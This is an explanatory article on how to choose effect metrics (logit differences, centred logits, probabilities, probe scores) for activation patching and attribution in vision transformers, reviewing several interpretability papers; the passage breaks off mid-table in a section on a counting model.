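# How to measure the effect of an intervention in vision models that have no token vocabulary

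## What an effect metric is, and what image models offer in place of next-token scores

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of a trained neural network turn its inputs into outputs. Much of this work uses interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation (one of the vectors that the network computes along the way), lets the rest of the computation run, and checks how much the output changes. Since the output is usually a long list of numbers, the researcher has to pick one number, called the effect metric, to measure that change.

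Choosing an effect metric is fairly easy for language models, because the network outputs a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To study why a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", an obvious candidate is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". Image models have no such vocabulary. Some output scores for a fixed list of classes, some output a vector that one can compare with captions, and some output only a vector.

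### How a vision transformer works

The vision transformer applies the architecture behind language models to images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version. The model cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P pixels, which gives HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 × 224 image and P = 16. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of D numbers, called the patch token. The model puts one more learned vector, the CLS token (for "classification"), in front of the patch tokens. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the image. The model then adds a position vector to every token, because nothing else in the sequence records where each patch was in the image.

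The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens through several heads. For every token, each head computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately, and its hidden units are the neurons. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has D = 768 and 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons whose importance could be scored.

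After the last layer, the model normalises the CLS state, and a class head multiplies it by one weight vector per class to produce the logits. The class head does not use the patch tokens, so their information can affect the logits only if attention carries it to the CLS token. The same weights process both kinds of token, although *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the normalisation before attention pushes the similarity between CLS and patch tokens close to zero.

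In the two equations, each step adds to a token's state without overwriting it. The state at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and shows that the heads of one layer act independently, each adding its own term. The paper studies language models, but the same algebra applies to vision transformers, so we can write the final CLS state as a sum with one term per head and one per MLP.

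### Activation patching and ablation

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe activation patching as three runs of the same model:

1. The clean run, on an input that produces the behaviour of interest. The researcher stores the activations.
2. The corrupted run, on a similar input that produces a different answer.
3. The patched run, on the corrupted input again, with one activation replaced by its stored clean value.

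If the clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, the corrupted one is about the Colosseum, and the patched run yields "Paris", then the patched activation carried something that matters to the answer. The same method works for images. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used a picture of two objects as the clean input and the same picture with one object removed as the corrupted one. Their metric was the logit for "two" minus the logit for "one". Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, found a single head in layer 11 of a vision transformer where patching only the CLS position flips the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie.

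Nothing in the procedure requires tokens or classes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) writes the effect with an unspecified scalar metric M, as M in the patched run minus M in the corrupted run. Researchers commonly divide this by the gap that the corruption opened:

normalised effect = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean score, and 0 means it changed nothing. Suppose a logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that brings it to 1 has a normalised effect of 3/6, or 0.5. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1: a patch that brings the logit difference to −3 scores −0.17, and one that brings it to 5 scores 1.17. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the formula to a model that reads values off bar charts, does not clip values outside that range.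 It also checks that no example has a clean–corrupted gap below 10⁻⁶, because dividing by a tiny gap can turn noise into a large effect. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses the same formula in number theory, on a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves from a CLS token.

A component may still be necessary even if patching it leaves the output unchanged, so *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, goes too far in explaining an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information sat elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the case of a component C that fires only if both A and B do. Copying A's activation from the clean run into the corrupted one changes nothing, because B is still corrupted. Copying it from the corrupted run into the clean one does reveal that A is necessary. If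 C fires when either A or B does, only copying from clean to corrupted finds them. That direction tests whether an activation is enough to restore a behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the behaviour can survive without it.

Ablation does not need a matched pair of inputs. The researcher runs the model on one image and replaces a component's output with zeros, its average over a dataset, noise, or its value on an unrelated image. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly advise against ablation when a good pair exists. Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and removing a component disturbs everything it does, while a pair that differs in one property isolates that property. This advice is harder to follow in vision, because replacing a tower with a temple is harder in a photograph than in a sentence. Some researchers use noise instead. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object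 Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to every visual token, which reduces accuracy to chance. Zhang and Nanda suspect that such noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as hiding the information, and their patching results changed when they switched from noise to word replacement.

### Attribution by gradients

Every patch costs one more run of the model. Patching each of 197 tokens at each of 12 layers of ViT-Base takes 2,364 runs per pair of images, before anyone has looked at a single head. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. It computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in one backward pass, and then approximates each effect as

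(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient estimate assumes that the metric responds linearly, but it often doesn't. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) repeats a known warning about saturated attention and quantifies it. If a head gives a token a small weight α, the underlying attention score has to rise by about log(1/α), or nearly 7 for α = 0.001, before the weight becomes large. Near the starting point, the gradient is almost zero, so the estimate misses an effect that a real patch would produce.

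Gradients can be computed from any scalar, so they don't require a class head. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. The method computes the gradient of one feature's activation in the final CLS token with respect to the patch tokens, then keeps the smallest set of patches that holds at least 80% of the total gradient norm. This finds the patches to which the feature is sensitive, but because a norm has no sign, they may include patches whose present content lowers the feature's activation.

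### Direct and total effect

Even with the metric fixed, "the effect of a head" can mean two things. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) borrows the definitions from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the output from altering a component and recomputing everything after it. The direct effect is the change from altering the component while holding all the others at their original values.

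The residual stream lets us compute a component's direct effect with little compute and no intervention. Suppose the metric is linear, with a direction w, such as the class-head weights for "tabby" minus those for "collie". If the component adds the vector C to the final CLS state, and the last normalisation divides by a scale S, the component's direct contribution to the metric is w · C / S, with the normalisation's learned gain folded into w. But a metric that reads only the CLS token gives patch tokens a direct effect of exactly zero at every layer, because they can reach the output only through a later attention head. A ranking by direct effect therefore omits patch tokens, even if the model depends on them heavily.

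Papers use the terms "direct effect", "indirect effect" and "total effect" inconsistently. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* calls the patched-minus-corrupted difference the "indirect effect", which McGrath and colleagues would call a total effect. It calls the clean-minus-corrupted gap the "total effect", which is the denominator of the normalised formula. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measured direct and indirect effects separately and found that they add up to roughly the total effect for the top heads of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small, although this isn't guaranteed outside linear models.

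McGrath and colleagues found that total effects were smaller than direct effects for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, even though removing a component should also damage whatever depends on it. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers changed their own outputs and compensated for about 70% of the resulting drop. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example in which a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. They call the 0.3 difference self-repair.

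Some of this repair involves no backup component. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head with nothing downstream except that normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the scales before and after ablation. If the correct logit was 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. A 2% change of scale hides more than half of the head. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this factor. Their models were language models, but a vision transformer has the same normalisation in the same place, so there is little reason to expect it to be exempt.

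### What changing the metric did in language models

Zhang and Nanda provide the clearest evidence that metrics deserve this much attention. They kept the patches the same and changed only the metric used to measure their effect.

Zhang and Nanda first studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that the model retrieves a fact while it processes the last token of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and patched MLP outputs at every token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They compared the summed effects at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens. The last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.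 When they used noise as the corruption, the ratios were 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by the second metric. The hypothesis therefore looks much better supported when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference.

The second experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", patched each head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Logit difference detected both harmful heads. Probability missed 11.10 because the original answer's probability in the corrupted run was already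 about 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the −0.027 threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither harmful head, while logit difference still detected both.

Under the "John"-for-"Mary" replacement, probability and logit difference yielded the same five helpful heads. But because probability cannot go below zero, we cannot use it to detect harmful components once the corruption has pushed it near zero.

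Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for this reason, and also because it cancels effects that are irrelevant to the choice being studied. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model predict a name, but doesn't affect the choice between John and Mary, so the subtraction removes its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda add that logits closely reflect how a transformer computes, since each component adds its own amount to them. Probabilities distort those amounts. By their figures, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

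It is unclear how much of this applies to images. Zhang and Nanda tested only decoder-only language models (models that predict each token from the ones before it), none larger than 6 billion parameters, and copied activations only from clean runs into corrupted ones. Metrics also don't always disagree. *Weight Patching* (2026), also about language models, compared two metrics, similarity to an internal vector and KL divergence (a measure of the shift in the whole output distribution), and they picked out nearly the same heads and neurons. *FLIP* (Juanico and Atienza, 2026), a study of models that take images and answer in text, takes the more careful position that conclusions from patching can depend on the chosen behaviour, metric, examples and ablation design.

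### What an image model offers

Joseph points out that vision has no standard dictionary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the usual training set for classifiers, are at best a makeshift vocabulary. When Joseph passed individual patch tokens through a class head, it classified the middle of a green apple as a bagel. Many models lack even those classes. CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and its image encoder outputs a vector in a space shared with a text encoder. DINO models learned from unlabelled images and normally have no output head.

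| What there is to read | Where it comes from | A possible metric | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class logits | A class head | Logit of class A minus logit of class B | The two classes |
| Similarity to text | CLIP's text encoder | Cosine between the image vector and a prompt's vector | The wording of the prompt |
| A probe's output | A linear classifier trained on frozen activations | The probe's score for a property | The property, the labels and the layer |
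| A bare vector | Any encoder, including the DINO family | Cosine with a reference vector, or distance moved | The reference |

All of these metrics except the distance project a vector from the model onto some direction w, with or without rescaling. A classifier already has its directions, CLIP derives one from a sentence, a probe learns one from labels, and for a bare vector the researcher may have to take one from another image. Each component's score depends on that direction. Suppose a model has two heads and a two-dimensional output, where the first head adds (3, 0) and the second adds (1, 2). The heads score 3 and 1 along the direction (1, 0), but 0 and 2 along (0, 1), so changing the direction reverses their ranking.

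### What to ask of a metric

A metric should have a sign, so that it separates components that help from components that hurt. The distance a vector moves from its original position can't do this because it is never negative. Cosine similarity to the clean output has the same defect when used to score ablations. The clean run scores 1, the maximum, so no ablation can improve on it and every component appears either useful or irrelevant.

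An effect metric should also not saturate. Probability saturates near both 0 and 1, and log probability saturates as the probability nears 1. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda with GPT-2 medium, log probability levels off after layer 17, once the right answer has become the model's top prediction, although the model's confidence can still grow a good deal. The gradient of a saturated metric is close to zero for every component.

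Specific metrics are harder to get in vision than in language. The difference between the "tabby" and "collie" logits cancels anything that raises all animal logits equally, while similarity to the single prompt "a photo of a tabby cat" includes the contribution of a head that detects fur. Even logit difference can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong logit and look like a partial repair. They advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, since each metric takes almost no compute compared with the run that produced the output.

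Finally, the metric should measure something that the model uses. Class logits meet this requirement because they are the model's output. A probe may instead measure information that the model doesn't use. Huang and Chang found tokens from which a probe accurately recovers the object count, although patching those tokens has no effect on the model's answer. An intervention scored with such a probe could appear to have a large effect without changing the model's behaviour.

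## Class scores in image classifiers: raw logits, centred logits, differences and probabilities

A classifier trained on ImageNet outputs 1,000 logits per image. Researchers commonly reduce them to a single effect metric in one of four ways, and the choice can change which components appear to matter, even for the same model and intervention.

### Four metrics from the same logits

Let y_k be the logit of class k, K the number of classes, t the target class and r a chosen rival.

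| Metric | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target logit | y_t | Every other class |
| Centred logit | y_t − (1/K) Σ_k y_k | Any amount added to all classes, and which of the other classes moved |
| Logit difference | y_t − y_r | Every class except t and r, and anything that moves those two equally |
| Probability | exp(y_t) / Σ_k exp(y_k) | Any amount added to all classes, and most changes once it is near 0 or 1 |

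The first three are linear in the logits. Probability isn't, but for a small change it behaves like a logit difference against many rivals at once. Its gradient with respect to an activation a is

∂p_t/∂a = p_t × Σ_k p_k (∂y_t/∂a − ∂y_k/∂a)

so each rival counts in proportion to its current probability. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the matching result for heat maps over an image: the map for a probability is a probability-weighted sum of the maps for target-minus-rival logits. The four metrics therefore differ mainly in what they subtract from the target. The raw logit subtracts nothing, the centred logit subtracts an equal share of every class, the logit difference subtracts one class, and probability subtracts mostly the classes that the model currently favours.

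### A worked example

Suppose a three-class classifier gives a corrupted image logits of 2 for tabby, 6 for collie and 2 for tiger cat. We want to know which components would restore "tabby" if we patched them. Patching component A adds 2 to all three logits, patching B adds 2 to both cat logits, and patching C subtracts 2 from the collie logit.

| Change in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby logit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
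| Centred tabby logit | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Tabby minus collie | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Tabby minus tiger cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tabby probability | 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

A and B have the same raw-logit score, although patching A changes no probability. C has a raw-logit score of zero, although patching it raises the probability of tabby from 0.018 to 0.107. B and C tie in every other row because patching B has the same effect as patching A and C together, and A scores zero on those metrics. B and C both push the model from dog towards cat, but none of the three components changes the difference between the tabby and tiger cat logits.

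If we estimate the same effects from the gradient at the corrupted logits, as attribution patching does, B and C each score 0.034 by probability instead of 0.089. The estimates are lower because the probability curve is nearly flat at tabby's starting logit and steepens as the logit rises. The other rows stay the same because those metrics are linear in the logits.

### Direct effects and class weight vectors

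The final CLS state z is the sum of what the components wrote to it, so each component has its own direct effect on y_t − y_r: its output, after normalisation, dotted with the difference of the two class weight vectors, u_t − u_r. For a component that wrote the vector c, this is

(u_t − u_r) · [γ ⊙ (c − mean(c))] / σ(z)

Here mean(c) is the average of the entries of c, σ(z) is the standard deviation of the entries of z, and γ is a learned gain that multiplies each entry separately.

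The divisor σ(z) depends on all the components together, so the terms add up only if we hold it at its value in the unaltered run. Removing a head also changes σ(z), and this rescaling causes part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. Within one image, every component has the same σ(z), so the division cannot change their order. In an average over many images, images with a small σ(z) count for more.

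### Why the raw logit is a poor metric

A deeper problem with direct effects on a single logit is that they can differ between models that make identical predictions. If we add the same vector to the weights of every class, all of an image's logits shift by the same amount and its probabilities stay the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a more general version of this symmetry and checks it on a random 10-class head, where 100 rewritten versions of the head gave the same probabilities to within 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴. The model's predictions therefore determine the differences between class weight vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

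Subtracting the same vector from every class's weights can reverse a ranking of heads by their effect on one logit. Suppose, ignoring the normalisation, that the weights are (2, 1) for tabby and (0, 1) for collie. Head 1 writes (1, 3), which adds 5 to the tabby logit and 3 to the collie logit. Head 2 writes (2, 0), which adds 4 to tabby and nothing to collie. Head 1 looks more important by the tabby logit. Subtracting (0, 1) from both weight vectors changes no predictions, but head 1 then adds only 2 to tabby, while head 2 still adds 4. The heads' effects on the logit difference are 2 and 4 in both versions.

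Gradients of raw logits have the same weakness. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same arbitrary function of the image to every logit can give the gradients any structure without changing the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map by weighting a layer's feature maps by the average gradient of a class score. The paper alters a convolutional classifier by adding the same term, which depends on one corner of the last pooling layer, to every logit. On a picture of a soccer ball, this badly distorts the heat map computed from the logit but doesn't change the one computed from the probability.

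Logit shifts shared by all classes also occur in ordinary classifiers. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from the logits of ResNet-152, a convolutional network. It finds that offsets to the logits reflect an image's contrast and sharpness, and that changing an image's brightness shifts the logits of a version trained to resist adversarial attacks. If vision transformers behave similarly, an attention head that responds to contrast could score well on the raw logit of every class without helping the model recognise any of them.

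The problem is specific to softmax, which gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit. In a classifier trained to answer yes or no for each class separately, raising every logit makes every class more likely.

### Logits or probabilities in gradient methods

One remedy is to explain the probability instead of the logit. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, so near-zero gradients close to the real image matter less. The paper expects this method to give more robust results with probabilities. It also suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option.

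Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found the opposite pattern. They retrained classifiers on a poisoned dataset so that a trigger pattern in the image controls the prediction, which means a correct attribution should point to the trigger. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better when explaining probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better when explaining logits. An experiment with known answers deserves more weight than an argument about gradients, but a planted trigger is unusual evidence for a class, and the result may not carry over to natural features such as fur and ears. Cai finds limitations in both scores and proposes a new one, ReST, to overcome them.

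Much of this dispute concerns gradients. Vanishing gradients are not a problem for a researcher who runs the patched model instead of estimating the effect from gradients. The remaining problems are shared shifts and saturation, and a logit difference avoids both.

### Choosing a rival among 1,000 classes

A logit difference requires choosing one competing class, and a 1,000-class model has 999 candidates. The centred logit avoids this choice by subtracting the mean over all classes. With many classes, though, it is little more than the raw logit with the shared shift removed, so it hardly changes when a component works by suppressing the main competitor. If the worked example had 997 more classes, each with a logit of −5 that B and C don't affect, B would raise the centred tabby logit by 1.996. C would raise it by only 0.002, because lowering one logit out of 1,000 hardly moves the mean.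 Both components would still raise tabby minus collie by 2, and their effects on the probability would still be close, at 0.088 for B and 0.080 for C.

A logit difference can be uninformative if the comparison class is too similar to the target. ImageNet has separate classes for tabby and tiger cat, and an attention head that detects cats in general raises both logits. The tabby logit minus the tiger cat logit measures only what distinguishes the two labels, which may be a slight difference in markings or an inconsistency in the labelling. If the two classes' weight vectors are nearly parallel, every component's score will be small and noise will affect the ranking more.

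Near-synonyms also affect probability. If the logits are 8 for tabby, 8 for tiger cat and 2 for collie, each cat class has a probability of almost 0.5. A component that adds 2 to both cat logits considerably strengthens the evidence for a cat, but it raises the probability of tabby by only about 0.0005 because collie's probability is already close to zero. The average logit of the cat classes minus the average logit of the dog classes would be a better metric for distinguishing cats from dogs.

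In activation patching, the class of the corrupted image usually serves as the rival class, as in Joseph's switch from tabby cat to Border collie. The patched head, head 4 in layer 11, gathers information at the CLS position from patches on the cat's ears and face. Direct logit attribution shows that the model starts to separate tabby and collie from banana at the eighth layer.

The demonstration counts flips in the top prediction, which is a very coarse metric. A fall in the logit difference from 0.1 to −0.1 counts as a flip, but a much larger fall from 4 to 0.5 does not. In the worked example, patching B or C alone halves the collie's lead without flipping the answer. Joseph reports no effect sizes and leaves open whether the head makes the same decision on other images that contain both a cat and a dog.

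Class weights can also help to interpret the model's intermediate states. The logit lens applies the class head to a token before the last layer, or to a patch token that the head would normally never receive. On a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, Joseph found that the lens labels the patches on the cat as cat and those on the toilet as toilet, although the model was trained with only one label per image. Applied layer by layer, the lens mislabels the animal as a dog before layer 9 and labels it a cat only before layer 10. Joseph notes that applying the head early amounts to deleting all the layers in between, so a strange label at an early layer may only mean that the state isn't yet in the form that the class head was trained on.

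### The residual replacement model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, use the centred logit to find circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a prediction. Their components are features from sparse autoencoders, trained on the residual stream at every layer. For each image they average a feature's activation over all tokens, since an image has hundreds of tokens and many carry similar features. They then score each connection from a feature u to a feature d in the next layer as

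I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the centred logit of the target class and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. This is attribution patching with the effect restricted to one path.

The search for a circuit runs backwards:

1. In the last layer, keep the k features with the largest effect on m.
2. In the layer before, add up each feature's connections to the features already chosen, and keep the top k.
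3. Repeat until the first layer.

Step 2 differs from earlier methods, which rank a feature by its connections to everything downstream. Because gradients are noisy in vision transformers, Kim and colleagues also correct them by pruning parts of the backward pass through attention and normalisation.

To test a circuit, they compute its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

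The formula has the same form as the normalised effect of a patch. Its value is clipped to between 0 and 1 and computed for circuits of many sizes, and the reported score is the area under the resulting curve. On 1,500 ImageNet images, the scores were 94.1% for a supervised ViT, 85.1% for DINOv2 and 82.3% for CLIP. Random circuits scored 30.2%, 27.5% and 27.0%, well above zero, presumably because the largest circuits on the curve contain most or all of the features. Without gradient correction, the same search scored only 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%.

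The scores for DINOv2 and CLIP are harder to interpret than the one for the supervised ViT because neither model comes with an ImageNet class head, and without one there are no class logits to centre. Kim and colleagues specify the backbones (DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with register tokens and CLIP ViT-B/16) but not the heads they attached. A head for CLIP could use text embeddings of the class names as its weights, or weights learned from labelled images, and these would give different directions and possibly different circuits. The 85.1% and 82.3% depend on both the backbone and the unspecified head, so the gap to 94.1% may partly reflect the heads.

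The circuits look sensible. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the supervised ViT's circuit starts with features for the colour green in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. The centred logit compares Granny Smith with the average of 1,000 classes, most of which are neither green nor round, so all of these features contribute to it. A logit difference against another green fruit might not depend on the colour features, only on the one specific to Granny Smiths.

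The method does not require a class score. Kim and colleagues also replace m with the activation of a single feature, and trace how a detector for upward curves in layer 3 draws on simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. They label late features using the logit lens as well as example images. They list Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig's *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) among the early studies of vision transformers that used tools such as the logit lens and linear probes.

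### Causal Attribution via Activation Patching

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to find the regions of an image that support a class. Its method, CAAP, uses a blank white image as the corrupted input, so it doesn't need a second photograph. For each patch of the real image, CAAP takes the activations of that patch and its eight neighbours and inserts them into the run on the blank image, from the first layer to two-thirds of the way through the network (layer 16 of 24 in a ViT-Large). The CLS token then combines information from one small region of real content and an otherwise blank image. The patch's importance is the resulting score of the target class.

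Two-thirds is a compromise. Izadi and colleagues compared how much each patch attends to patches of the same object and to other patches. The difference grows through the early layers, peaks around the middle and then shrinks, so late patch tokens carry more information about the rest of the scene. Patching one token without its neighbours gave the worst results, while the type of blank image (black, white, average colour or noise) made little difference.

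Copying clean activations into a blank run also detects redundant evidence, such as a cat's two ears when either ear alone is enough for the model to recognise the cat.

Izadi and colleagues' diagram of CAAP labels the class score as a softmax probability. CAAP would therefore not rank a region higher for raising all logits equally, whereas a ranking by the raw target logit would. CAAP doesn't subtract the blank image's score, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that score is the same for every patch.

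The maps were evaluated on 500 ImageNet images by deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the target-class score as more pixels are replaced. With a good map the score drops quickly, so the area under the score curve is small. Insertion starts from a blurred image and reveals the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

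| Model | CAAP deletion (lower is better) | CAAP insertion (higher is better) | CAAP insertion minus deletion | Best other method, insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.67 | 73.42 | 30.75 | 22.79 (ViT-CX) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 34.35 | 75.88 | 41.52 | 30.97 (Libra IxG+) |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.11 | 80.09 | 36.98 | 28.51 (ViT-CX) |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.56 | 64.84 | 33.28 | 35.77 (Libra IxG+) |

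CAAP had the lowest deletion score on all four models, although its lead over Grad-CAM on DeiT3 (31.56 against 31.81) is well within the margin of error. On insertion, it led clearly on ViT-L and DINOv2, essentially tied with another method on CLIP, and came fifth on DeiT3. The location of the intervention also matters. When Izadi and colleagues pasted each region's pixels, instead of its activations, into the blank image, deletion on CLIP worsened from 34.35 to 43.86, while insertion hardly changed (75.33).

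### Choosing and judging by the same score

Both systems have a circularity problem. Kim and colleagues choose features by their estimated effect on the centred logit, then grade the circuit by how much of the centred logit it recovers. Izadi and colleagues rank patches by the target-class score, then grade the ranking by the same score. If the score misses something, both the selection and the grade will miss it too.

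In the example with 1,000 classes, suppose the full model contains both B and C, which together bring tabby, collie and tiger cat to a three-way tie at 4. A search by centred logit keeps B, which has an effect of 1.996, and drops C, which has an effect of 0.002. The resulting circuit has a faithfulness of 1.996/1.998, or 99.9%, but it still predicts collie by a margin of 2. It recovers only 50% of the change in tabby minus collie and 29% of the change in probability.

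Kim and colleagues provide evidence that the judging score matters in practice. They compared their search with Cross-Layer Attribution, an earlier method that chooses units by their interactions across internal layers and doesn't use the output logits. They had to reimplement this method because its creators had released no code. They measured faithfulness and what they call causality, which is how much ablating earlier features in the circuit reduces the activations of later ones.

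| Circuit | Faithfulness, % (ViT / DINOv2 / CLIP) | Causality, % (ViT / DINOv2 / CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 / 27.5 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 33.9 / 31.1 |
| Cross-Layer Attribution | 56.3 / 41.3 / 36.7 | 57.2 / 54.8 / 55.1 |
| Kim and colleagues' search | 94.1 / 85.1 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 54.8 / 53.8 |

Kim and colleagues' search leads the older method by 38 to 46 points on faithfulness, but on causality it ties on one model and is slightly behind on the other two. They give the natural explanation that the older method selects for effects on later layers and theirs selects for effects on the output. Each method does best on the measure closest to its own selection rule. The faithfulness scores are still meaningful, since a circuit meant to explain an output should reproduce it, but a 40-point lead is weak evidence that one circuit describes the model's internal computation better than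 the other.

The problem is milder for CAAP because it builds its map by patching activations, while the test removes or reveals pixels. An error peculiar to patching should therefore lower its test score. Optimising for the test also doesn't guarantee a good result. Metric-Driven Attributions, a rival method that optimises its maps for measures such as insertion and deletion, reached an insertion-minus-deletion score of only 5.10 on ViT-L in Izadi and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the tests it optimises for differ in detail from the ones used there. Yang and colleagues emphasise a separate weakness of deletion. An image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training set, so the class score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the evidence is gone.

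The maps can also be checked without the class score, by comparing them with hand-drawn outlines of the object. Izadi and colleagues counted how often the highest-ranked pixel falls inside the outline. CAAP succeeded for 73% of images on ViT-L, compared with 53% for the best other method. On DINOv2, CAAP led on both deletion and insertion but succeeded for only 41% of images, compared with 45% for ViT-CX, a difference within the margin of error. Comparing maps with outlines is also biased, because a correct map scores badly whenever the model relies on the background.

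Kim and colleagues' most convincing check uses such cases. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known misleading cues, such as graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, they found the cue's feature in the circuit of a single image and ablated it. They then measured how well the model separates images that contain the real object from images that contain only the cue. The average area under the curve rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy went from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, a method that analyses the whole training set of each class, reached 0.917. A person had to pick the misleading feature out of each circuit, but the improvement came on other images and in a task that the circuit search had not optimised.

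## A counting model, scored by its class head and by probes

Huang and Chang patched the tokens of a small counting model and used the class head to measure the effect of each patch. They also trained linear probes on the same tokens to find where the count could be decoded from the activations. The two methods often identify different tokens.

### The model and the six patches

Huang and Chang fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count from 1 to 10 objects. The model has 12 layers, uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and was first trained on ImageNet. The objects are black squares that fill one patch and black bars that fill three. They line up with the patch grid, so each patch is entirely black or empty, and a researcher can replace an object's tokens without changing the rest of the image. The dataset has 100 images per count, a quarter of them held out for testing, and the fine-tuned model counts every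 image correctly.

In the main example, the clean image contains a square (A) and a bar (B), and the corrupted image contains only the square. The metric is the logit difference between "two" and "one". Huang and Chang applied six kinds of patch, each to one layer at a time.

| Activation copied | From | Into | Change in the answer | Layers where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar B | Two-object run | One-object run | 1 to 2 | Early |
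| Empty patches in B's place | One-object run | Two-object run | 2 to 1 | Early |
| Square A | Two-object run | One-object run | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square A | One-object run | Two-object run | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS token | Two-object run | One-object run | 1 to 2 | Final |
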